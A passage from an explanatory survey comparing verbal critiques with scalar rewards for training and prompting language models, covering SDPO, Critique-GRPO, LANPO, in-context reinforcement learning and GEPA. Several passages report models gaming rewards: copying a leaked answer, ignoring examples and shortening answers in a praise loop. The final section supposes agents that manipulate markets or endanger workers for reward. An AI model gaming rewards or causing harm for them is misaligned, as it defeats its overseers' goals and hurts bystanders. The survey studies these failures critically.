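| Rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The new method therefore roughly tied with the best method based on scores. Luo and colleagues say that it works without verifiers, conversion to scalars or data filtering, but their experiment used all three to some extent. They discarded questions on which the model's eight answers were all right or all wrong, and had GPT-5-nano comment on one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. The result shows that a model can learn about as much from comments as from scores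 when both come from the same reviewer, but not that training can work without checking the answers.

The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt called the answer incoherent and unfocused. Casual comments in the style of ordinary users also worked, though the average score on the mathematics tests was 2.5 points lower than with professional-sounding reviews.

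Training on words can go wrong in much the same way as training on scores. When the praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training made the next answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. They also argue that their method avoids reward hacking, because GPT-5-nano gave their method's answers lower scores than GRPO's even though the two were equally accurate. This is weak evidence, since GRPO's higher scores did not come with lower accuracy.

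### The scalar behind the praise

Luo and colleagues also prove that the ideal version of their policy maximises a scalar. For a particular piece of praise, c⁺, it is the policy π that maximises

E[log p(c⁺ | x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. The first term rewards answers that are likely to earn the praise. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), which penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. It is 0 when the two agree.

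The proof combines the two terms into a single average,

E[log (π₀(y | x) × p(c⁺ | x, y) / π(y | x))].

The product in the numerator is the same as before and equals Z × P(y | x, c⁺), where Z is the sum of the products over all answers. The objective is therefore log Z − KL(π ‖ P). Since log Z is fixed and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals P, the objective is highest there.

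In the example with three answers, the ideal policy scores log 0.27, or −1.31, and the starting model scores −1.67. A policy that always gave the excellent answer would score lower than both, at −2.41, because the penalty for moving so far from the starting model is 2.30.

Luo and colleagues write that their method reopens the debate about the reward hypothesis. Earlier critics such as Skalse and Abate had offered counterexamples but no way to learn without scalars. However, the proof shows that once the user has chosen the praise, a scalar and a penalty define the ideal policy, so the method provides no example of a goal that a reward cannot express. The penalty is not strictly a reward, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the answer, but ordinary reinforcement learning for language models often uses the same penalty.

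The method does have a practical advantage, because developers don't have to calculate the scalar. Nobody knows the exact probability that a person would write a given sentence about a given answer, but developers can easily collect the sentences people do write. One trained model can also serve many goals, because each piece of praise defines a different scalar. These are good reasons to train on words, but they aren't evidence for or against the reward hypothesis.

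### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

The feedback-conditional policy treats a comment as a label for the whole answer, while Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses the comment to find which tokens caused the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question. They then add the feedback to its prompt, and the model recalculates the probability of every token in its existing answer instead of writing a new one. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards the recalculated ones.

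In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this comment, the same model assigns a much lower probability to the "+ 1". Suppose that probability falls from 90% to 30%, while the probability of a closing bracket in its place rises from 5% to 60%. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so the "+ 1" gets −1.10 and the bracket gets +2.48. Most other tokens keep nearly the same probability, so their advantage is close to 0.

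The loss that training minimises is

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where f is the feedback and the dot stands for every possible next token. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with feedback the self-teacher. The algorithm holds it fixed during each update, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Between updates, the self-teacher follows the original model slowly. When it followed at full speed, training eventually broke down.

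The main test was a set of 131 competitive programming problems. The programming environment gave feedback by reporting error messages and failed tests. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem had passed, the self-teacher also received that solution. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback separately in shorter runs. Accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with passing solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The error messages therefore helped a good deal, but mainly when combined with solutions selected by a pass-or-fail check. In another test, they averaged the token advantages so that every token in an answer received the same number, as in GRPO. This worked less well than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so SDPO's gain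 over GRPO came partly from the extra information and partly from better credit assignment.

SDPO also did better than GRPO when the environment returned only a score, averaging 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%. Two models answered science questions and chose software tools. The "feedback" was one of the model's own correct attempts at the same question, which was selected using the reward and revealed the answer. Because there were no outside comments, the improvement shows that an algorithm can get more out of a score by comparing failed attempts with successful ones.

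SDPO scored lower than GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, and about two-thirds of its average lead came from one model's results in chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, with fewer repeated calculations and fewer interjections such as "Wait".

The method works only if the model can understand the feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and on a model with 1.5 billion weights it did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two methods helped a very small model but slightly hurt a larger one.

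Words have the clearest advantage when the model has never succeeded, because every reward is then 0 while the error messages still differ. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They used SDPO to update the model's weights after every 16 attempts at a single problem. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for trying again and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

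### Learning from a second attempt

Users want a good first answer, even from a model trained with critiques. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model that answered, received a critique and answered again, and they rewarded both answers. The model became better at responding to critiques, but on most tasks its first answers were hardly better than those of a model trained with GRPO on single answers.

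They propose two remedies. One is to train the model to give its second answer straight away, without a critique. The reward minus a baseline still determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each second answer, so the choice of baseline is important. Suppose a quarter of the first answers and all of the second answers are right. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the second answers, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, even though the critiques worked. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers, which gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75.

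The other remedy is to train the model to predict the critique as well as earn the reward. Every word of the critique is then a training target, even when the answer fails.

The table compares the first answers of Llama 3.1 8B after training. In Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is a score out of 10 from an AI judge.

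| Task | GRPO | Imitating second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains on the puzzles are very large, but the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the learner, and GRPO on single answers did not use its critiques. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the method that imitates second answers did worse, so the content of the critiques helped. The test does not show whether the critiques helped by explaining the learner's mistakes or by passing on information about the solution from the larger model.

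### Moving towards a better teacher can lower the reward

Self-distillation methods such as SDPO rely on the assumption that if feedback makes the teacher better than the student, training the student to resemble the teacher will improve the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this is not always true, even for an ideal update.

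Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, for an average reward of 0.40. The teacher chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 1% and 49%, for an average of about 0.51. They differ most on the middle answer, which the student chooses 60 times as often as the teacher. An idealised SDPO update with a step size of 0.1 makes the student choose that answer less often and the other two more often, changing its probabilities to 14%, 48% and 38%. Its average reward falls to 0.38 because the worst answer gains more probability than the best.

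Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem with a different loss, the forward cross-entropy, which averages −log π(y) over the teacher's choices instead of the student's. An ideal update then moves each of the student's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, to 14%, 54% and 32%, and the average reward rises to 0.41. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a small enough step of this kind always improves the student when the teacher is better.

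The second problem is a shortcut in how SDPO calculates its updates. The full gradient has two parts. One reduces the disagreement between student and teacher at each token, and the other discourages early choices that lead to disagreement later. SDPO leaves out the second part by treating the earlier tokens as given. For example, a program may fail because of a poor design chosen in its first line. The teacher might disagree with the student only on the later lines affected by that choice, so SDPO would correct those lines and keep the design.

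Agrawal and colleagues prove that the shortcut can lead to a strictly worse policy. In their example, the agent makes two choices in a row, and student and teacher disagree on only one of the branches that follow the first choice. The shortcut does not update the first choice, so the policy stays where it started, with an average reward of 1/3. The full gradient changes the first choice and raises the average reward to 2/5.

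Their own method, DistIL, uses both the new loss and the full gradient. It is a variant of DAgger, an older technique in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. On the science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% against SDPO's 73.0% with one model, and 71.9% against 68.8% with another. On the programming problems, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. SDPO's flaws therefore seem to have a modest effect in practice. The programming result is also evidence from a second team that SDPO can beat GRPO.

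In their hardest test, Agrawal and colleagues used 738 mathematics problems, including many that a small model had failed in all 512 attempts. The feedback was the full reference solution. GRPO did not change the models' performance because every reward was 0, and training the models to imitate the solutions made them worse on most tests. DistIL improved them, which shows that self-distillation can make good use of a known solution, though a solution gives much more information than a critique.

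### Adding critiques to GRPO

Critique-GRPO keeps the reward as the training signal and uses feedback in words to help the model produce better answers for the reward to reinforce. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply GRPO as usual unless all of a model's attempts at a question fail. In that case, the model receives a critique of each attempt and revises it. The method then adds some of the revisions to the group of original attempts, choosing correct ones first. Training treats the revisions as answers to the original question, so the model learns to produce them without a critique.

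Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. The shortest only states that the answer is wrong. The second adds the correct final answer. The third is a step-by-step analysis by another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ends with a verdict, which also sets the reward. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Critique of failed attempts | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
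|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" and the correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2 points even when the only feedback was the word "incorrect", which contains no more information than a reward of 0. This part of the gain must come from the extra attempts and the changes to the algorithm. Revealing the correct answer added less than a point, and a step-by-step critique added about two points more than that. In a separate test on questions that a trained model kept failing, the model corrected 55% of them with step-by-step critiques, but only about 7% with either of the shorter forms of feedback. Being given the answer apparently helps a model little if it cannot work out the steps.

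Theory supports the same conclusion, as it did for the pupil with the ten-step problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a problem with L steps and S options at each step, the number of attempts falls from about Sᴸ to about S × L if a critique identifies the first mistake, and to about L if it also gives the correction. The calculation assumes that the critiques are right, but only about 60% of the step-by-step critiques on the hard questions were valid.

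The size of the improvement is less certain than the averages suggest. On Qwen2.5-7B, nearly two-thirds of the method's lead over Dr. GRPO comes from AMC 2023, a test of just 40 problems, where the score rose from 40.0% to 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Revisions based on critiques raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to tokens in the revisions that the model would rarely have written itself. Feedback in words can lead the model to a good solution, but the model loses most of the benefit if the algorithm gives that solution too little weight.

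One result suggests that the critic need not be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B criticised its own attempts, it averaged 68.1%, almost the same as with step-by-step critiques from another model. At every number of attempts up to 256, it also solved more AIME problems than a model trained with GRPO. The gain therefore went beyond reliability, the only improvement Yue and colleagues found from training on reward alone.

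### Information leakage and behaviour collapse

Feedback that helps a model answer a question can be useless or harmful when training rewards the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, found that Qwen2.5-7B did better on AIME problems when it could correct its earlier attempts or look at solved examples. But when they put similar material into the prompt during reinforcement learning, both kinds failed.

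The first failure was information leakage. When the prompt contained the correct answer to the training problem, accuracy in training rose sharply, but accuracy on new problems was no better than with GRPO. If the prompt states that the answer is 42, the model can get the full reward by writing 42 at the end of any argument, so it learns to copy the answer.

SDPO often also shows the model a correct solution, but it does not reward copying. The model writes its answer before it sees the solution, and training changes only how it answers when no solution is shown. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its answer with the solution in view and was rewarded for it. A method that imitates second answers, such as Song and colleagues', falls between these two approaches. If a critique reveals the answer, the second answer may be correct but badly reasoned, and the model will still learn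 to reproduce it.

The second failure was behaviour collapse. Li and colleagues gave the model correct solutions to other problems as examples, but it learned to ignore them and answer directly, which was easier and earned the same reward.

LANPO (Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization) addresses both failures. To avoid leakage, it has the model review its own earlier attempts without being told whether they were right. To avoid collapse, it gives the model only lessons from similar problems, shortened to general principles and common mistakes, and the model must discuss them before it answers. The model writes all of these reviews and lessons itself. A numerical reward still determines which answers to reinforce, and some training attempts use no feedback in words, so that the model does not come to depend on it.

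The improvements were small when the trained models answered without help. On four mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% after GRPO, 64.0% after training with reviews and 64.9% after training with lessons. The model trained with reviews reached 67.8% when it could correct its answers during the test. Much of what it had learned was therefore how to correct its answers. Training with reviews and lessons together gave 62.9%, less than either alone.

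## Numbers against words when the model's weights stay fixed

When feedback goes into the prompt instead of changing the weights, a score loses most of the advantages it has in training, because no algorithm averages it over thousands of attempts or multiplies it by a gradient. The score is just a few characters of text, and it helps only if the model can infer from them what to do differently. Even so, words have not easily outperformed scores in experiments.

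### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The best-known methods for putting written feedback in the prompt date from 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model answers a question, critiques its answer, revises the answer and repeats the process, without needing a reward. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model makes an attempt, finds out how well it did and writes a short reflection, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. After failing to boil water in a simulated kitchen, for example, it might write that it should fill the cup before turning on the stove.

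Both methods rely on the model to diagnose its own mistakes. If it misunderstands the task, its critique will probably repeat the misunderstanding, and later attempts will build on it.

### Learning from a list of attempts and scores

Kefan Song, Amir Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, leave out the critique and give the model only scores. They borrow the first half of their title from the 2021 paper by Silver and his co-authors, but their claim is narrower. It is that language models are capable of in-context reinforcement learning, which means improving from past attempts and their rewards in the prompt while the weights stay the same. Their method repeats four steps:

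1. The prompt lists the model's earlier attempts with their rewards, followed by the task and an instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. An evaluator gives the attempt one or more rewards. It can be a program, a separate reward model or the same language model with a different prompt.
4. The attempt and its rewards join the list.

The instruction is either to explore, by writing something completely different from every earlier attempt, or to exploit, by using those attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two, and another lets the model choose.

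In the Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored each step, giving 3 if the remaining numbers could definitely make 24, 1 if they probably could and 0 if they could not. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt began with 10 − 4 = 6, which left 6, 9 and 13 and scored 3. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, left 7 and 9 and scored 0. From these scores, the model could identify the second step as the mistake and keep the first, which can lead to a solution because 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24.

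The table gives the results for this game and for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini earned up to 100 points per task for reaching subgoals. "Best of N" means making independent attempts and keeping the best. Each figure is based on a method's best attempt so far, so the first column is the share of 100 problems that a method solved at least once in 50 attempts.

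| Method | Game of 24 (% solved) | ScienceWorld (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N | 49 | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 |
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90 | 88 |
| Scores, model chooses | 84 | 87 |

The lead in the Game of 24 is very large. However, GPT-4.1 also solved 47% of the problems in a single answer when the prompt asked it to reason at length, so 50 attempts with verbal feedback solved no more than one long answer did.

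In a writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a different one of four unrelated sentences, and it scored its own drafts for coherence from 1 to 10. A separate judging model preferred the text from the score-based method in 59% of comparisons with Reflexion, 86% with Self-Refine and 94% with best of N.

The results in competition mathematics are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the AIME and in the HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

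| Model and contest | No feedback | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B thinking, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B thinking, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
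| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Scores gave the best result in four rows, tied for best in three and did worse than Self-Refine in one. In that row, a model that reasons at length before answering got 80.0% with scores and 83.3% with Self-Refine's self-written critiques. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is one problem, and most of the leads for scores are only a few problems. Self-Refine also won 52% of the comparisons on the writing task with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

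### Whether the model uses the scores

A model that improves over many attempts may be learning from the attempts themselves rather than from the rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues therefore tested their method with parts removed or changed. Performance fell when they set every reward to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts. It was also much worse when they left out the rewards and always told the model to explore. But neither test of the reward isolates its effect. Setting every reward to 0 implies that even the good attempts failed, and the version without rewards also had a different instruction.

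Their most convincing test used 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. Given only a paper's title, the model had to reproduce the abstract. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that appear in the model's version. If the abstract has 100 words and the score rises by 0.01 when the model adds "bandit", the model can infer that the word is in the real abstract. After 200 attempts the score reached 0.59, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. Part of the gain may come from longer abstracts, because ROUGE-recall does not penalise extra words, but without using the score the model would have had little basis for choosing which words to keep.

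They also tested whether Qwen3-32B processes the rewards internally. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much each part of the context affects what the model writes next. The researchers randomly labelled earlier drafts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each draft received. Attention varied significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to drafts with high rewards, and a somewhat larger number attended more to drafts with low rewards. The reward therefore affects the model's processing, but this doesn't show that the model makes good use of it.

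In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model benefits from seeing the rewards for its earlier attempts. Qwen-3.5-9B worked on programming problems and ScienceWorld with those attempts in the prompt. In some runs, each attempt appeared with its true reward. In others, the researchers reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, replaced them with random ones or left them out. The model did clearly better with earlier attempts than without them, but random rewards or none worked about as well as true ones, and reversed rewards did only slight harm.

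The researchers then gave six models the same five attempts at each problem and changed only the rewards. Attempts with true rewards improved the results in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14. The count of 14 probably understates the effect of reward, because ties did not count as wins.

The models seem to have improved largely by imitation. When Qwen-3.5-9B saw ten earlier programs without rewards, 34% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16% without seeing them. Adding true rewards raised the share that matched the best program from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowered the share that matched the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. Both changes are in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but moving the best program to the end of the list, with its reward unchanged, raised the share that matched it to 13.2%.

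These findings weaken the claim that models in general do reinforcement learning in their prompts, but they do not refute it. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models. They showed the model at most ten attempts at a time and gave each program only one score, while the models playing Game of 24 saw a score for every step and a much longer list of attempts. Their results cast more doubt on the ScienceWorld gains than on the test with unseen abstracts, because they also used ScienceWorld.

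### Bandit tasks and a theory of learning in context

A bandit task is a purer test of learning from reward. The learner repeatedly chooses among several options, like slot machines, whose average payouts it does not know. General knowledge doesn't help, because the learner has no reason, before playing, to expect the third machine to pay better than the fifth. It has to explore enough to find the best machine without wasting too many turns on the others. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. A learner that tries each once, sticks with whichever paid out and breaks ties at random ends up on the worse machine 40% of the time.

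Language models have not done well at in-context reinforcement learning. According to Song, Moeini and colleagues, the models in earlier studies often needed artificial help and still could not compete with standard algorithms. Small networks trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning did better. In a 2023 study by Laskin and colleagues, one such network improved on new bandit tasks even though the best options were the opposite of those in its training.

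Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, explain how a network could acquire this ability. They start from a learning rule that, in its simplest form, gives each option a a preference of

s(a) = (c/t) × (G(a) − λN(a)),

where t is the number of attempts so far, G(a) is the total reward from option a, N(a) is how often the learner has chosen it, and c and λ are constants. The rule turns these preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, then mixes in a small amount of random exploration. Suppose that after ten attempts, option A has earned 3 in six tries and option B has earned 3 in four. With c at 10 and λ at 0.5, A has a preference of 3 − 3 = 0 and B has one of 3 − 2 = 1. Before the random exploration, the learner picks B with a probability of 73%. The constant λ works like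 the baseline in a policy gradient.

The rule needs only two running totals for each option. A simplified attention layer can compute these easily because it adds up contributions from everything in its context. Yu and colleagues prove that if such a layer trains on unlimited and sufficiently varied examples of the rule in use, it will reproduce the rule exactly for any list of past choices and rewards, including lists from tasks with new payouts.

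The proof shows that a network with even one layer can learn from reward without changing its weights. But the network in the proof learned by copying a reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary language models learn mostly from human text, and the proof does not show that they learn the same algorithm from it.

### What a fair comparison would require

Song, Moeini and colleagues describe their comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion as essentially one between scalar and verbal feedback. This gives scalar feedback too much credit, because the methods also differed in several other ways.

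The model wrote all the verbal feedback itself, so that feedback contained no facts the model lacked. The ScienceWorld points and the abstract scores, however, came from outside the model. A critic who had read the real abstract could have named the missing topics. These experiments therefore do not show how scores compare with comments from an informed person, a compiler or a stronger model.

The feedback also differed in detail. In the Game of 24, the reward identified the step that went wrong, so a good part of its success may come from credit assignment. In the writing task, Reflexion received the coherence scores, unlike Self-Refine, and performed much closer to the score-based method. This suggests that some of Self-Refine's deficit came from missing information, although Reflexion also received the scores in the Game of 24 and did no better there.

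Finally, the methods compared in ScienceWorld kept different records of earlier attempts. The score-based method kept every action, observation and reward, Self-Refine kept a summary of each attempt with its critique, and Reflexion kept only its reflections. Methods with more complete records did better. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier attempts help even without rewards, so the fuller record could explain part of the score-based method's lead.

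An experiment could isolate the effect of the feedback's form by keeping the evaluator, the record and the number of attempts the same, and expressing the same facts in numbers or in words. In the Game of 24, the model would receive a 3 or a 0 after each step in one group of runs, and "24 is still possible" or "24 is no longer possible" in another. A third group could add an explanation, to measure how much the extra information helps, and a fourth could include the attempts with no feedback.

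Two recent designs come close to comparing numbers with words as feedback, but they change the information along with the form. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Dense Feedback for LLM Policy Synthesis in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that controls a group of agents. The model receives either the average reward alone or the average reward plus other measures, such as equality, with written definitions of them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents with fixed weights either a one-bit verdict after each task or the right answer.

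As with the pupil's ten-step problem, more informative feedback reduces the number of attempts a learner needs, whether it comes as words or numbers. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 options earns a reward. A learner that sees only rewards may need to try nearly all of them, but ten comments are enough if a critic says each time which half of the remaining options contains the right one. The critic could give the same help with a 0 for the first half and a 1 for the second. Words are more convenient, though, because a language model already understands them and nobody has to design a code for each new kind of mistake.

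### Rewriting prompts with GEPA

The strongest evidence for words with fixed weights comes from a method that rewrites a system's instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a model can learn more from reading about an attempt than an algorithm can learn from its score. GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. It starts with a simple prompt and builds up a pool of alternatives as follows:

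1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and tries it on a few training tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the full record of each attempt, the score and any feedback in words, such as an error message. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
4. If the score does improve, GEPA tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

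GEPA picks the prompt to build on from those that have the top score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many. Later prompts can therefore keep useful instructions from one that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one kind of problem. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

The table compares it with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each task.

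| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
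| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 to GRPO's 48.9 and used about a sixth as many attempts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer attempts is for IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts.

More than 90% of GEPA's net lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both involve searching for documents in several stages. In HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's prompt adds an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A short explanation can fix that kind of mistake at once. Skill at competition mathematics is harder to put into instructions, which may be why GRPO did better on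 the AIME.

GEPA edits prompts while GRPO edits weights, so the two differ in more than the form of feedback. Other methods of improving prompts offer a closer comparison. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and examples mainly by their scores, raised the average by 5.6 points. TextGrad and Trace, which both use feedback in words, raised it by 6.1 and 3.3 points, and GEPA raised it by 12.2. Feedback in words therefore did not always produce a larger gain than scores.

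GEPA also relies heavily on numbers. The model proposes changes with the help of written reflection, and GEPA keeps or discards them based on their scores. It spends most of its attempts on validation, where it uses only the scores. When Agrawal, Tan and colleagues kept the written reflection but always revised the prompt with the best average score, the gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. About half of GEPA's improvement on those tasks thus depended on how it used the scores to choose which prompts to revise.

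### Later tests of GEPA

Other researchers have reproduced some of GEPA's gains, though the main test did not include GRPO. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the revisions. On 250 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. For DeepSeek, part of the gain came from rules about how to present the final answer. The longer prompt made Qwen process 63% more tokens per problem, although it answered faster.

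On HotpotQA, GEPA did not help either model. DeepSeek's score fell from 81.5 to 80.9, and for Qwen GEPA found nothing better than the original one-line prompt. This only partly conflicts with the earlier result, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones. The models did not have to search, so they did not need the search advice that had helped so much before.

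Giummarra and colleagues also show how scores can mislead a method that tries many prompts. If none of k new prompts is really better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and a σ of 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points in validation, and the gain disappeared on new questions. Another method, SkillOpt, which edits a page of written advice, raised Qwen's validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points but lowered its score on new questions by 3.2.

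Written lessons can also be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which used the computer tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first set of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the new text was lessons about individual tasks. The prompt from the first set seemed to contain details copied from those tasks, which is consistent with its poor transfer to later ones. Training on scores can overfit in the same way, but here an engineer could read the prompt and delete the overly specific lines.

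## What scalar reward means for safety

An agent can earn a high reward while doing harm. The reward may leave out something people care about, or the agent may find a way to raise it without doing the task. A more capable agent will find more of these opportunities, so the choice of reward matters more as agents improve.

### Performance and safety in one number

"Reward Is Enough" uses an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, which might go on to quarry stone and build a corporation, to illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in the same example. It closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. An agent that earns 1 for each pebble has no reason to spare the beach or the people who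 live near it. In a milder example, software agents trade home-generated electricity on behalf of households. An agent rewarded only for comfort and low bills could learn to bluff or manipulate the market, since doing so might save the household money.

A designer can subtract a penalty for harm, but if the penalty is fixed, the agent will still cause the harm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose a warehouse can run its robots at three speeds. The robots receive a reward of 1 for each parcel and lose a fixed amount of reward for each near miss with a worker.

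| Speed | Parcels a week | Near misses a week | Score if the penalty is 140 | Score if the penalty is 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000 | 4 | 440 | 360 |
| Medium | 650 | 2 | 370 | 330 |
| Slow | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

With a penalty of 140, the robots go fast and endanger someone four times a week, because 600 extra parcels outweigh penalties of 560. With a penalty of 160, they go slowly. No penalty will make them choose the medium speed, even if the manager wants it. Medium comes closest at a penalty of 150, where it scores 350 and the other two speeds score 400 each.

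Weighted sums have the same limit here as in the food and water example, where no weighting favoured the balanced diet. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that a suitable weight can be hard to find even when one exists, because behaviour may change abruptly as the weight changes. In their work on preventing side effects, agents with a single reward took much more time and effort to tune on some problems than agents with several.

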